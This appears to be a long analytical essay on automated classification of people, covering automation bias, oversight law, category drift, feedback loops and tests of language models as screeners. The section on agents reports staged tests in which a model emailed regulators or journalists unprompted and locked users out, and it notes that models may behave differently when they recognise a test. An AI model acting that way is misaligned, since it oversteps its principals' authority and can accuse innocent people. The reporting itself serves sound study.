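In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected another argument for avoiding responsibility for automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had sold a lender a score for a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On that reasoning, a company like TransUnion would find it harder in the EU to leave the determination to a car dealer.

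An experiment can measure how strongly people rely on a score. Suppose loan officers review the same 200 files, with the score visible in some and hidden in others. If they refuse 60 percent of applicants with a bad score when they can see it and 15 percent of the same applicants when they cannot, seeing the score causes most of the refusals. A high rate of agreement between the officers and the score would not prove this on its own, because both might be right.

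Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties have not started for the systems that matter most here, because an amending law, which the law firm Cooley dates to July 2026, postponed them. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives December 2, 2027 as the new start date for systems on the Act's Annex III list, which includes those that decide on public benefits. The list does not mention sanctions screening, and the Act exempts military uses. Robodebt's division by 26 might not have counted as AI under the Act, since the Act's definition is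 meant to exclude rules written entirely by people.

Knowing that an automated aid can be wrong gives people only limited protection against its errors. The students in the cockpit experiment knew this and followed the aid anyway. A later study by Skitka's group found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. In the same study, crews of two did no better than people working alone. That result is relevant to the Act's strictest rule, which requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Unlike the crews, the two people must verify the match separately, but they will normally be comparing the same two faces. The Act also lets governments waive the rule for police and border work where they consider it disproportionate.

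### Human judgment in the Pentagon's rules

American policy on weapons is looser still. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this standard does not require a person to approve each target. A commander can meet it by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that selects targets itself.

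The directive also excludes anything that is not a weapon system, so software such as Maven, which only recommends targets, seems to fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

The rule may soon change. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth in a letter how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, and who was responsible for reducing harm to civilians. The deadline passed on September 3, but the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous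 Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee has endorsed a bill that would write the phrase about human judgment into law. The bill would make it harder for a defense secretary to drop the phrase, but would not settle how much judgment is appropriate.

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review or a share of false flags that reviewers must catch. An army could show that a person approved every name on a list without showing that any reviewer had ever rejected a wrong one.

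### Green's critique of oversight rules

Green, who co-wrote the pretrial study, has made the best-known case against relying on such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed about 40 policies and identified two flaws. First, people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies create a false sense of protection, which makes it easier for governments to justify adopting algorithms that are faulty or should not be used at all, and to shift the blame for errors onto the staff at the end of the process.

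The first claim needs qualifying, because much of the laboratory evidence comes from people with no training and no stake in the outcome, and in the hotline study ordinary officials corrected a faulty system without being asked to. But those officials had better conditions than most reviewers in the cases described earlier. Even among the fraud findings in which staff had played some part, Michigan's agency later reversed 44 percent.

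Defenders of human review can also reply that an imperfect check is better than none. A reviewer who rejects half the false flags in the opening example spares 4,995 people. Whether the reviewer deserves credit for this depends on what the agency would have done without review. If it would have acted on every flag, the reviewer prevented 4,995 wrongful harms. If no court or parliament would have let it use so poor a classifier without human review, the review made it possible to harm the other 4,995 people. Robodebt and MiDAS suggest that some agencies will act on unreviewed flags anyway, so both situations occur, and Green's second claim is strongest for systems that still need someone's permission to operate.

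Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before launch. A simple test could supply that evidence. The agency could attach false flags to files it knows to be innocent, mix them into a trial queue, and count how many of those flags its own staff reject when working at the speed the job will require. It would need at least a few hundred such files, because staff who reject 20 out of 20 false flags in a trial could still be missing 1 in 7 overall.

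## Experiments and models of category drift

A trial queue of known files measures how well reviewers work on the day of the trial. A year later, the same staff may apply a looser standard, or the same standard to a different population. Sometimes officials loosen a standard on purpose. According to its officers, the Israeli military did this when it broadened its definition of an operative. Categories can also shift without anyone deciding to change them.

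### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical studies

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, ran seven experiments on how people apply a category when its members become rare. In the first, 21 students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second, in colors from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each dot was blue. At the start, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. That share then fell in steps to 6 percent for some students and stayed at half for the rest. Students with a steady mix judged the last 200 dots much as they had judged the first 200. Students whose share of blue dots fell began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

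The same thing happened with less trivial categories. When threatening faces became rare, 48 students sorting computer-generated faces began to see milder ones as threats. Another 84 students acted as an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4 percent, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a natural remedy for itching.

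Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, repeated two of the experiments with 120 people. When a dot was one third of the way from purple to blue, 19 percent of young adults called it blue early on, and 73 percent did after blue dots had become rare. Among people over 60, the figure rose from 30 to 58 percent. The shift was smaller for research proposals. The share of young adults who rejected a borderline proposal rose from 33 to 50 percent, and older adults showed no reliable change.

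Warnings did not prevent the shift. Levari and colleagues told one group that blue dots would definitely become less common, but the group still widened the category. Asking other students to judge each color the same way throughout did not help either. When the researchers also promised $10 to the five most consistent students, the shift was about 30 percent smaller on their statistical measure but did not disappear. Stronger incentives might do more, since students had only a small chance of winning $10.

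Conversely, when blue dots became more common, students called fewer borderline dots blue. A real increase in fraud might therefore make caseworkers more lenient toward borderline claims.

### Replications and the role of feedback

Later results are mostly positive, but some are weak. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024), 138 students decided whether short descriptions of behavior described signs of mental illness. The category widened as clear cases became rare, but the effect was small and the study had only about a 65 percent chance of detecting it.

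Clearer Thinking, a group that repeats published psychology experiments, failed to reproduce a 2022 study in which young women judged more bodies overweight after seeing many thin ones. The group doesn't consider this strong evidence against the effect. Judgments were most likely to shift for bodies somewhat heavier than the researchers had expected, and the design included very few of those. If the software drew images evenly, each woman saw only four or five of them in the last 450 trials.

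The low-prevalence effect is a more serious puzzle because it goes the other way. People who search for something rare become less willing to report it. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback could explain the difference. They analyzed the answers of 51 people who judged blue and purple dots twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Both times the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 percent. People called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are answering "no" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that many of their mistakes are false alarms.

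Feedback may also have a lasting effect. In a second experiment, using rounded and bumpy shapes, people who received feedback in the first round did not widen the category after the feedback stopped.

In visual search, the evidence that rarity widens categories is more mixed. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made searchers less willing to report a target, especially when they got feedback after every answer. In more realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards or cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed this reluctance without reliably widening the category. But in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), 98 people searching for a letter without feedback raised more false alarms when the letter was rare.

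A benefits officer who never learns which fraud findings were wrong is much like Lyu's participants who received no feedback. However, the officer both searches a file and judges what is in it, so these experiments are not enough to predict which way the officer's standard will move.

### Why people's standards move

The psychologist Robert Wilson explained the shift with a model of two ordinary habits. People judge each item partly by contrast with the ones just before it, so a borderline dot looks bluer after a run of purple ones. They also tend to repeat their recent answers, which works against the shift. Devine and colleagues applied Wilson's model to their data and found that older adults repeated their answers more, which may be why their standards moved less.

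Another explanation comes from range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item by its position among the others they have recently seen. Albrecht and Spektor report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that Levari tested this in 2022 by adding more extreme examples of the rare category, so that borderline items kept their relative position. The shift shrank or disappeared. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports that the mix of colors changed how similar people found them, even when people weren't asked to categorize them. This suggests that perception may change as well as the choice of label.

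An official may decide cases hours or days apart, so it matters which explanation is right. If people mainly contrast each item with the last one, the effect should fade when cases are far apart. The research proposals, which came about five seconds apart, produced a smaller shift than the dots, which came less than a second apart. But if people compare each case with a remembered range of cases, their standard could keep moving for months.

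Levari and colleagues assigned people to conditions at random, so their experiments are good evidence that rarity alone can widen a category, even among people with no reason to want more blue dots. They are poor evidence of how far a category widens in an office, because the participants judged by quick impression, whereas a caseworker has written criteria and a file. Caseworkers have much more room to widen a vague criterion such as "suspicious living arrangements" than a precise one such as "undeclared income above 1,000 euros".

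An agency could measure the shift in its own staff's standard by putting old files back into the queue under new dates. If staff now confirm 40 of 100 borderline files that they cleared three years ago, their standard has moved, whatever the psychological cause. Occasionally showing staff clear cases of fraud might hold the standard steady, as Levari's extreme examples did. But like planted true matches, it could make them more willing to confirm false flags.

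Software may drift in the opposite direction. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on correctly labelled examples in which one category became rare. When they tested it on data where that category was rare, 99 percent of the items it assigned to the category belonged there, but it found only 61 percent of the members. Because its training supplied the right answers, the network is more like people who get feedback than like Levari's students. If an agency retrains its classifier on recent cases, the software could therefore miss more true members while human reviewers confirm more doubtful ones. Language models can classify without such training, so they need separate tests.

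### Records that confirm the search

A category's apparent boundaries can also move because records influence where officials look. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* with a mathematical model of software such as PredPol, which uses past crime records to predict where police should patrol. What officers find on those patrols then goes into the records.

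The model is an urn that holds balls of two colors, one color for each district. Each day someone draws a ball to decide where a single officer goes and then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that color.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the urn does not reliably settle at an even split. If it starts with one ball for each district, a district's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If it starts with 60 balls for one and 40 for the other, the split will probably stay within ten points of 60 to 40, because the district that gets more patrols also produces more records. If the crime rates differ even slightly, for example 10 percent in the first district and 11 percent in the second, the officer eventually goes to the second district every day.

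A simplified version that uses average results shows how this happens. Suppose a benefits agency makes 1,000 checks a year and divides them between two equally large districts in proportion to the number of rule-breakers found in each the year before. In district A, 10 percent of claimants are breaking the rules, and in district B, 11 percent do.

| Year | Checks in A | Checks in B | Finds in A | Finds in B |
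|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 20 | 141 | 859 | 14 | 95 |

In year 2 the checks match the true rates, with 52.4 percent of them in B. After that, B gets a larger share of checks than its true rate justifies. By year 20 the records contain almost seven times as many offenders from B as from A, although B's true rate is only a tenth higher. An honest claimant in B is then six times as likely to be checked as one in A. Total finds have meanwhile risen from 105 to 109, so a manager could reasonably think the method is improving.

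Someone who cared only about the number of finds could defend sending every check to district B. Ensign and colleagues instead assume that each district should receive police in proportion to its share of crime, which is a choice about fairness and coverage as well as efficiency. Even a manager who rejects that assumption would be wrong to read the year 20 records as a measure of how honest each district is.

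The researchers' urn model keeps its old records, so it changes more slowly than this example but reaches the same result. They also ran it with data from Oakland, California, starting from past police records and using public health data to estimate drug use. Between the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7 percent of the police, but the model eventually sent all of them there. When they simulated PredPol itself, its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle on the right split.

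Their correction is to discard each district's finds in proportion to its share of the checks. In year 20 of the example, B received 86 percent of the checks, so the agency would discard 86 percent of B's 95 finds and keep about 13. It would discard 14 percent of A's 14 finds and keep about 12. The remaining records reflect the true ratio of 11 to 10. Dividing finds by checks in each district would give the same ratio without discarding data. The agency can do either without access to the vendor's code.

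Crimes that residents report don't need this correction, because they don't depend on where the police went. Including them also weakens the feedback loop. By the researchers' formula, if reported crimes and crimes that patrols find carry equal weight in the example, B's share settles at 53.6 percent instead of 100. The error is larger when the two districts differ more. And some categories, such as membership of an armed group, have few neutral witnesses to report it.

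Both the correction and the benefit of residents' reports depend on the generous assumption that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere. If inspectors in B search harder, or count a missing signature as fraud, they will find more fraud per check even if claimants are equally honest. Discarding some of the finds does not remove that error, and Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might fail in that case. Their simulations show that the way software counts can create a loop even if every officer is fair, but they cannot show how much of any real police force's patrol pattern came from such a loop.

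### When the population changes and the classifier does not

A classifier can also become less accurate even when the software and its users behave as before. Machine-learning researchers distinguish these cases by what has changed.

| What changes | Example | What an agency can detect without newly checked cases |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate | Fewer claimants cheat, but cheats and honest claimants each look as they did before | Fewer flags, which reveal the new base rate only if the error rates are unchanged |
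| The features | More claimants are self-employed, but a self-employed claimant is as likely to cheat as before | The change itself, by comparing new data with old |
| The relation between features and category | A new law permits second jobs that used to count as fraud | Nothing, if the data looks the same |

Suppose an agency screens 100,000 claimants with a classifier that has 80 percent sensitivity and a 2 percent false-positive rate. At first, 5 percent of claimants cheat. Then the agency simplifies its forms, and the share who cheat drops to 0.5 percent.

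| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants who cheat | 5,000 | 500 |
| True flags | 4,000 | 400 |
| False flags | 1,900 | 1,990 |
| Precision | 68% | 17% |

The classifier still distinguishes cheats from honest claimants as well as it did before, so a vendor who retested it on the original sample would find nothing wrong. But only one in six of its flags is now correct, down from two in three.

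The agency could notice that flags had fallen from 5,900 to 2,390 and work out the new base rate:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here the formula correctly gives (0.0239 − 0.02) / (0.8 − 0.02), or 0.5 percent. It fails badly if the error rates have changed too. In the earlier example of 100 couriers among 50,000 residents, shelling led more people to drive at night and raised the false-positive rate from 1 to 6 percent. If the rule catches 90 of the couriers, an analyst who still assumes the old rate would estimate that the district has 2,900 couriers. The analyst can see from the data that behavior has changed, but would have to investigate to learn whether the new night drivers are couriers or bakers.

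A steady number of flags does not prove safety either. A steady rate of matches hid HMRC's accidental switch to a five-year look-back. In Minab, the official database entry stayed the same after the building changed, so software that monitored only that database would not have detected the change.

Checking a random sample of flags is more reliable, and a small sample is enough to detect a large fall in precision. Of 30 flags, the agency in the example would expect about 20 to be right before the change and 5 after it. Detecting a drop from 68 to 60 percent would take roughly 300 flags. The people who check the sample must also apply the original standard. If their idea of fraud has widened as fraud became rarer, they will confirm more of the false flags, and measured precision will fall less than true precision.

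### Quotas and savings targets

When the base rate falls, an agency may lower its threshold to keep meeting a fixed caseload target. Suppose managers are used to 5,900 investigations a year and insist on that number after cheating has fallen. Staff would have to lower the threshold until the classifier flagged 3,510 more people, even though the definition of fraud had not changed. Even if the classifier then caught 450 of the 500 cheats, the other 5,450 flags would be false, and precision would fall below 8 percent.

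If managers demand 4,000 fraud findings and only 500 claimants cheat, at least 3,500 findings must be false for staff to meet the quota, however capable the AI classifier is. Staff could report a shortfall instead, and we can't predict from the arithmetic whether they would. But a manager whose budget depends on meeting the quota has a reason not to ask them to.

Savings targets create similar pressure, because an agency can meet them by finding more debts or by claiming more from each person. The Australian government counted on savings from Robodebt, although earlier reviews had probably found most of the money. In such a case, good evidence that few people owe anything looks to the budget office like poor performance by the agency.

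Replacing the quota with a target for precision would remove the reward for false findings, but staff could meet that target by pursuing only the easiest cases. Setting no number of findings in advance would be safer. The agency could estimate the rate of cheating each year from a random sample of claimants, including people it had not flagged, and lower its expected savings when that rate falls.

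## Tests of language models that classify people

A more capable classifier, such as a language model that reads the whole file and looks up what is missing, could have prevented some of the failures described so far. Sergio Ramirez's year of birth was on his credit report, Ahmad Zaidan's job was public knowledge, and an internet search could have found the school in Minab.

A better classifier would have made less difference to the welfare scandals, where much of the harm came from Australia's income averaging and the Dutch all-or-nothing repayment rule. No model can account for a train journey that nobody recorded. And if an army widens its definition of an enemy operative, a better classifier will find more of the people who fit the wider definition.

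It is less clear whether language models avoid human errors of judgment, such as neglecting base rates. Researchers have tested this repeatedly, but often on models that companies have since replaced.

### Base rates

Older models neglected base rates, as the Harvard doctors did. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4 made this mistake about as often as people do. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues found that models improved rapidly on ten questions from psychology experiments on how people form beliefs. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, and the later Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten, though a smaller version of the later model answered only five. All three Gemini models are now obsolete, and today's models can probably answer such questions easily.

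Textbook questions usually state the base rate, but a model reading a case file has to estimate it. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since replaced, supply every number. In the test scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after it was told that one of the two had performed surgery. It also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery.

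The models' answers were close to what Bayes' theorem implied from their own estimates. But in at least 99 percent of trials, they estimated that exactly zero percent of nurses perform surgery. A false-positive rate of zero makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so a single report of surgery proves that someone is a doctor, whatever the base rate. This does no harm here because nurses hardly ever operate. But a model that estimated that honest claimants never forget to declare a job would, even with correct arithmetic, give every claimant with an undeclared job a 100 percent probability of fraud.

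The order of the questions also affected Claude's answers. When Claude estimated the surgery rates first, it gave a probability of 100 percent in all 210 sessions. When it estimated them last, its median answer was 95 percent. On the same facts, an agency with a 99 percent threshold would have acted in the first case and usually held back in the second.

Vitali and Banaji also described a person who had reasoned the same way as the models. Both models' responses condemned that person more strongly than human participants did. A model that checks officials' work might therefore flag reasoning that it would use itself.

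### False alarms in screening tests

A model that solves a probability puzzle may still screen people poorly. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two models on 385 computer logs, 4 of which showed an employee acting against the employer. On average, about 9 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's flags were right, and about 2 percent of GPT-4o's. These figures imply that both models caught nearly all the real threats but also flagged many ordinary logs.

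*OrgForge-IT* (2026) compared newer models on records from a simulated company. The final verdicts of DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B had identical F1 scores, a common measure that combines precision and sensitivity, but DeepSeek escalated 3 people for investigation while Llama escalated 41.

*AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tested models on simulated bank transfers, some of which involved money laundering. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, flagged 85 percent of the criminal transfers (1,062 of 1,251) and 87 percent of the innocent ones (2,168 of 2,502). The likelihood ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was just under 1, so the model's flags were no use as evidence. Boosted trees, an older machine-learning method, caught only 57 percent of the criminal transfers but had a likelihood ratio of 11.

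| Task | System | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Insider threats in computer logs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10% |
| | GPT-4o | 45% |
| Insider threats in a simulated company | DeepSeek v3.2 | 2% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 81% |
| Simulated money laundering | GPT-OSS-120B | 87% |
| | Boosted trees | 5% |

The laundering test used a reduced set of transfers, so its rates may not hold for a bank's ordinary traffic, and none of these language models is among the strongest available today. Still, the errors were mostly false alarms. *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025) also reports that language models tended to classify legitimate requests in conversations as fraud. Perhaps asking a model to look for fraud implies that fraud is present. The Federal Reserve researchers' models, by contrast, sharply reduced false positives when comparing names, so an agency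 cannot assume that a model good at one screening task will be good at another.

### Stated confidence

An agency that applies a threshold to each person's score needs calibrated probabilities. When a model is calibrated, about 90 percent of the classifications it makes with 90 percent confidence are correct.

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026. Jev returns a probability for each option a customer defines, and its vendor describes it as calibrated. The average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy was about 28 percentage points on a hate speech dataset, whose task was the closest to judging a person's conduct. The gap was about 10 points on financial news and smaller on the other three datasets.

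The researchers also resampled the data to make some categories more common and others rarer. Across 2,000 such changes, Jev's calibration error grew on average by at most one point more than that of a conventional classifier trained for the task. Jev's confidence on hate speech was already a poor guide to whether it was right, and the resampling added comparatively little error. However, the resampling did not change how the members of each category behaved.

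Labelled examples helped much more than corrections that didn't use them. With only 100 to 250 labelled examples, the conventional classifier became more accurate than Jev on hate speech. A benefits agency could collect that many by investigating a sample of claimants.

### Wording and earlier cases

Small changes in a prompt can change how a model classifies the same text. Iqbal and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3.5-4B the same financial news items in a different prompt format, and its score rose by 9.6 points out of 100.

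In the money laundering test, the prompt affected which laundering pattern GPT-OSS-120B wrongly reported in innocent transfers. When the prompt included worked examples, the model most often reported "fan-out", in which one account pays many others. Without them, it most often reported "gather-scatter", in which money from many accounts is pooled and then sent to many more. An investigator who saw either answer would have had a specific, plausible accusation and no sign that another prompt might have produced a different one.

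An agency could test each file with several differently worded prompts and treat any disagreement among the answers as a reason not to act. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the answer is right, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

Nobody seems to have repeated Levari's experiments on a language model that screens people for fraud or violence. The nearest evidence is about shopping. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) gave models eight example decisions before a test decision and varied how many of the examples were purchases for pleasure. The models chose the premium product in 49 percent of test decisions when none of the examples were purchases for pleasure, and in 74 percent when all eight were. The effect was weaker when it was obvious what kind of purchase the test decision involved.

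If the result carries over to suspects, a model that had just read eight fraud cases would be more likely to classify a borderline ninth as fraud. This is the opposite of the drift in Levari's students, who widened a category when its members became rare. An agency can largely prevent the model's drift by starting a new session for each file, but an agent that works through a long queue in one session could still drift.

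### Names, ages and dialects

The best-known test of dialect is a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, which covered models up to GPT-4. They gave the models a defendant's words in either African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked for a verdict. The models convicted about 69 percent of the speakers of African American English and about 62 percent of the speakers of standard American English.

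In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models, nearly all released in 2025 or later, choose between two job applicants for 76 occupations. They varied one applicant's name to suggest race and gender, and changed the graduation date to suggest age. They tested each model before and after the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

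After that later training, the models matched applicants' skills to jobs better but were 3.6 percent less likely to choose an older applicant. This shift appeared in eight of the ten models. For one family of models, the researchers traced it to the training stage that had most improved the matching, so training that improves a model's overall judgment can also introduce a bias against one group.

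### When every institution makes the same mistake

A person wrongly refused by one bank can normally try another, but this helps much less if both banks use the same model. Suppose ten banks each screen the same 100,000 innocent people and wrongly refuse 1 percent of them.

| | Ten models with independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People refused by at least one bank | about 9,560 | 1,000 |
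| People refused by all ten | almost certainly none | 1,000 |

Each bank has the same false-positive rate in both columns, so no bank would see a difference in its own figures. With the shared model, fewer people are refused, but anyone refused by one bank is refused by all of them.

Computer scientists call many institutions' reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with a field of identical crops that one disease can destroy. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each institution and still leave society worse off than separate, noisier judgments would.

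The largest measurement of real decisions comes from hiring and does not involve language models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4 million job applications that pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on online games, screened for 156 employers. Its models rejected 42 percent of applications on average. If rejections at that rate were independent, about 1 in 6,000 people who applied for ten positions would be rejected from all ten. In fact, 4 percent were. Some of them may have been weaker candidates. But the researchers also analyzed an earlier study that sent fictitious résumés to 108 large American companies, which used a variety of screening methods, and found no more repeated rejections than chance predicted.

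Using different language models would not solve the problem, because they make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had been guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

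The later training that Bone and colleagues studied also made models more alike. It raised the share of applicants whom the models systematically excluded to 17.3 percent, from 5.6 percent. The share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across the groups compared, and age accounted for most of the difference.

A second model's opinion is therefore worth less than it seems. If N models have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth roughly this many independent models:

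N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of one model answering forecasting questions, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, so ten were worth about 2.2. If a bank uses a second copy of a model to check the first one's sanctions matches, the second copy will probably miss many of the same errors.

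*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the analogy with crops proves little against monoculture, but takes more seriously the objection that one algorithm uses less information than many. In a labor market, someone still gets each job even if employers share an algorithm. Kim and colleagues cite an argument that applicants can benefit on average, because those with several offers can choose among them. This defense does not extend to sanctions or fraud checks, because employers with limited vacancies must turn somebody away, while banks don't have to refuse a fixed number of innocent customers. With a shared model, however, correcting a single error could clear a wrongly flagged person everywhere.

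### Account bans and reports to the police

AI companies also classify their own users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag accounts and trained staff who then review them in context. Staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. It therefore requires stronger evidence for a police report than for a ban, which makes sense because a report can do far more harm to an innocent user.

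Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for bans. The appeal figures for the earlier period come from No AI Lockout, a campaign that attributes them to Anthropic. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
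| Share of banned accounts that appealed | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold, while the share of banned users who appealed hardly changed. The bans may have become less accurate, or Anthropic's reviewers may have become more generous. The figures don't show which, because they also include people banned for breaking other terms or using the service from an unsupported country, and the mix of reasons for bans may have changed. As with welfare appeals, the figures provide little information about the 96 percent who never appealed.

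Users cannot contest a decision they don't know about. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, June 2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to tell people when it rejected or downgraded their requests on national security grounds.

In the hardest case so far, a ChatGPT user killed eight people, six of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026, and then died by suicide. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the user's account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that staff had reviewed and banned the account but had not told the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI discovered the attacker's second account only after the police released the attacker's name.

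OpenAI says it had already loosened its rules for reporting users before the shooting. O'Leary wrote in the February 26 letter that the company changed its criteria "several months ago", so that a user no longer has to mention a target, means and timing before staff can report them. The company says it would have reported the account under the new criteria. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked exactly when it made the change. After the shooting, OpenAI promised to strengthen the criteria further, set up a direct contact with Canadian police and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems.

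The Logic reported that the minister asked experts at the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new rules. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argued that voluntary promises were not enough and that Canada needed enforceable obligations.

The new criteria deliberately widen a category, with good reason, since few people planning a massacre will type out the date and place. But suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A system that reported 90 of the 100, along with one innocent user in 100,000, would send the police 90 real cases and about 5,000 false ones. That might be acceptable if officers began with a discreet inquiry, but much less acceptable if they arrived armed at 5,000 homes. OpenAI's published account of its process does not give the number of people it reports or the number who turn out to be dangerous.

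Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April, and others affected filed 30 more in September, when British Columbia also sued. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports the allegation that staff recommended alerting the police and that the company's global affairs team overruled them. OpenAI denies it. In a Korean legal column, *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, 정 (2026) writes that a company may be negligent if it stays silent and may breach privacy law if it reports a user. A company that screens conversations may face more liability than one that never looks. If the plaintiffs win, AI companies will have the same kind of incentive as banks to tolerate false alarms.

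### Agents that act on their suspicions

OpenAI's staff decide whether to call the police, but an AI agent with access to email could contact the police itself. Anthropic tested this before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one staged scenario, the model worked for a drug company and found evidence of falsified clinical trial data. When its instructions encouraged it to take initiative, it sometimes emailed regulators or journalists without asking anyone. In other tests, it locked users out of their systems. Anthropic warned that such actions could misfire if the agent had incomplete or misleading information.

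In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues tested models from several companies and found that the rate of reporting varied widely between model families. Agents reported more often when their instructions told them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or when they had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. An employer's instructions could therefore influence an agent's decision to report someone as much as the evidence does.

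Both sets of tests used scenarios in which someone was guilty of misconduct, so they show how often an agent acts against guilty people but provide little evidence of how often it would accuse innocent ones. Researchers could measure false accusations by giving agents files that look incriminating but have an innocent explanation elsewhere in the records. For example, one file could show a payment to an official, and another could show that the official is the manager's landlord. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so good behavior in a staged scenario may not predict their behavior in real use.

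### The case for delegation and the case against it

Supporters of delegation point out that the alternative, human judgment, is often bad, as it was in the Michigan fraud cases that staff had worked on. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts similar arguments from people who worked on Project Maven. One blamed delays in deploying AI for a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians and did not involve Maven. Another, who had seen American forces hit by their own side, said an algorithm "would never have taken that shot".

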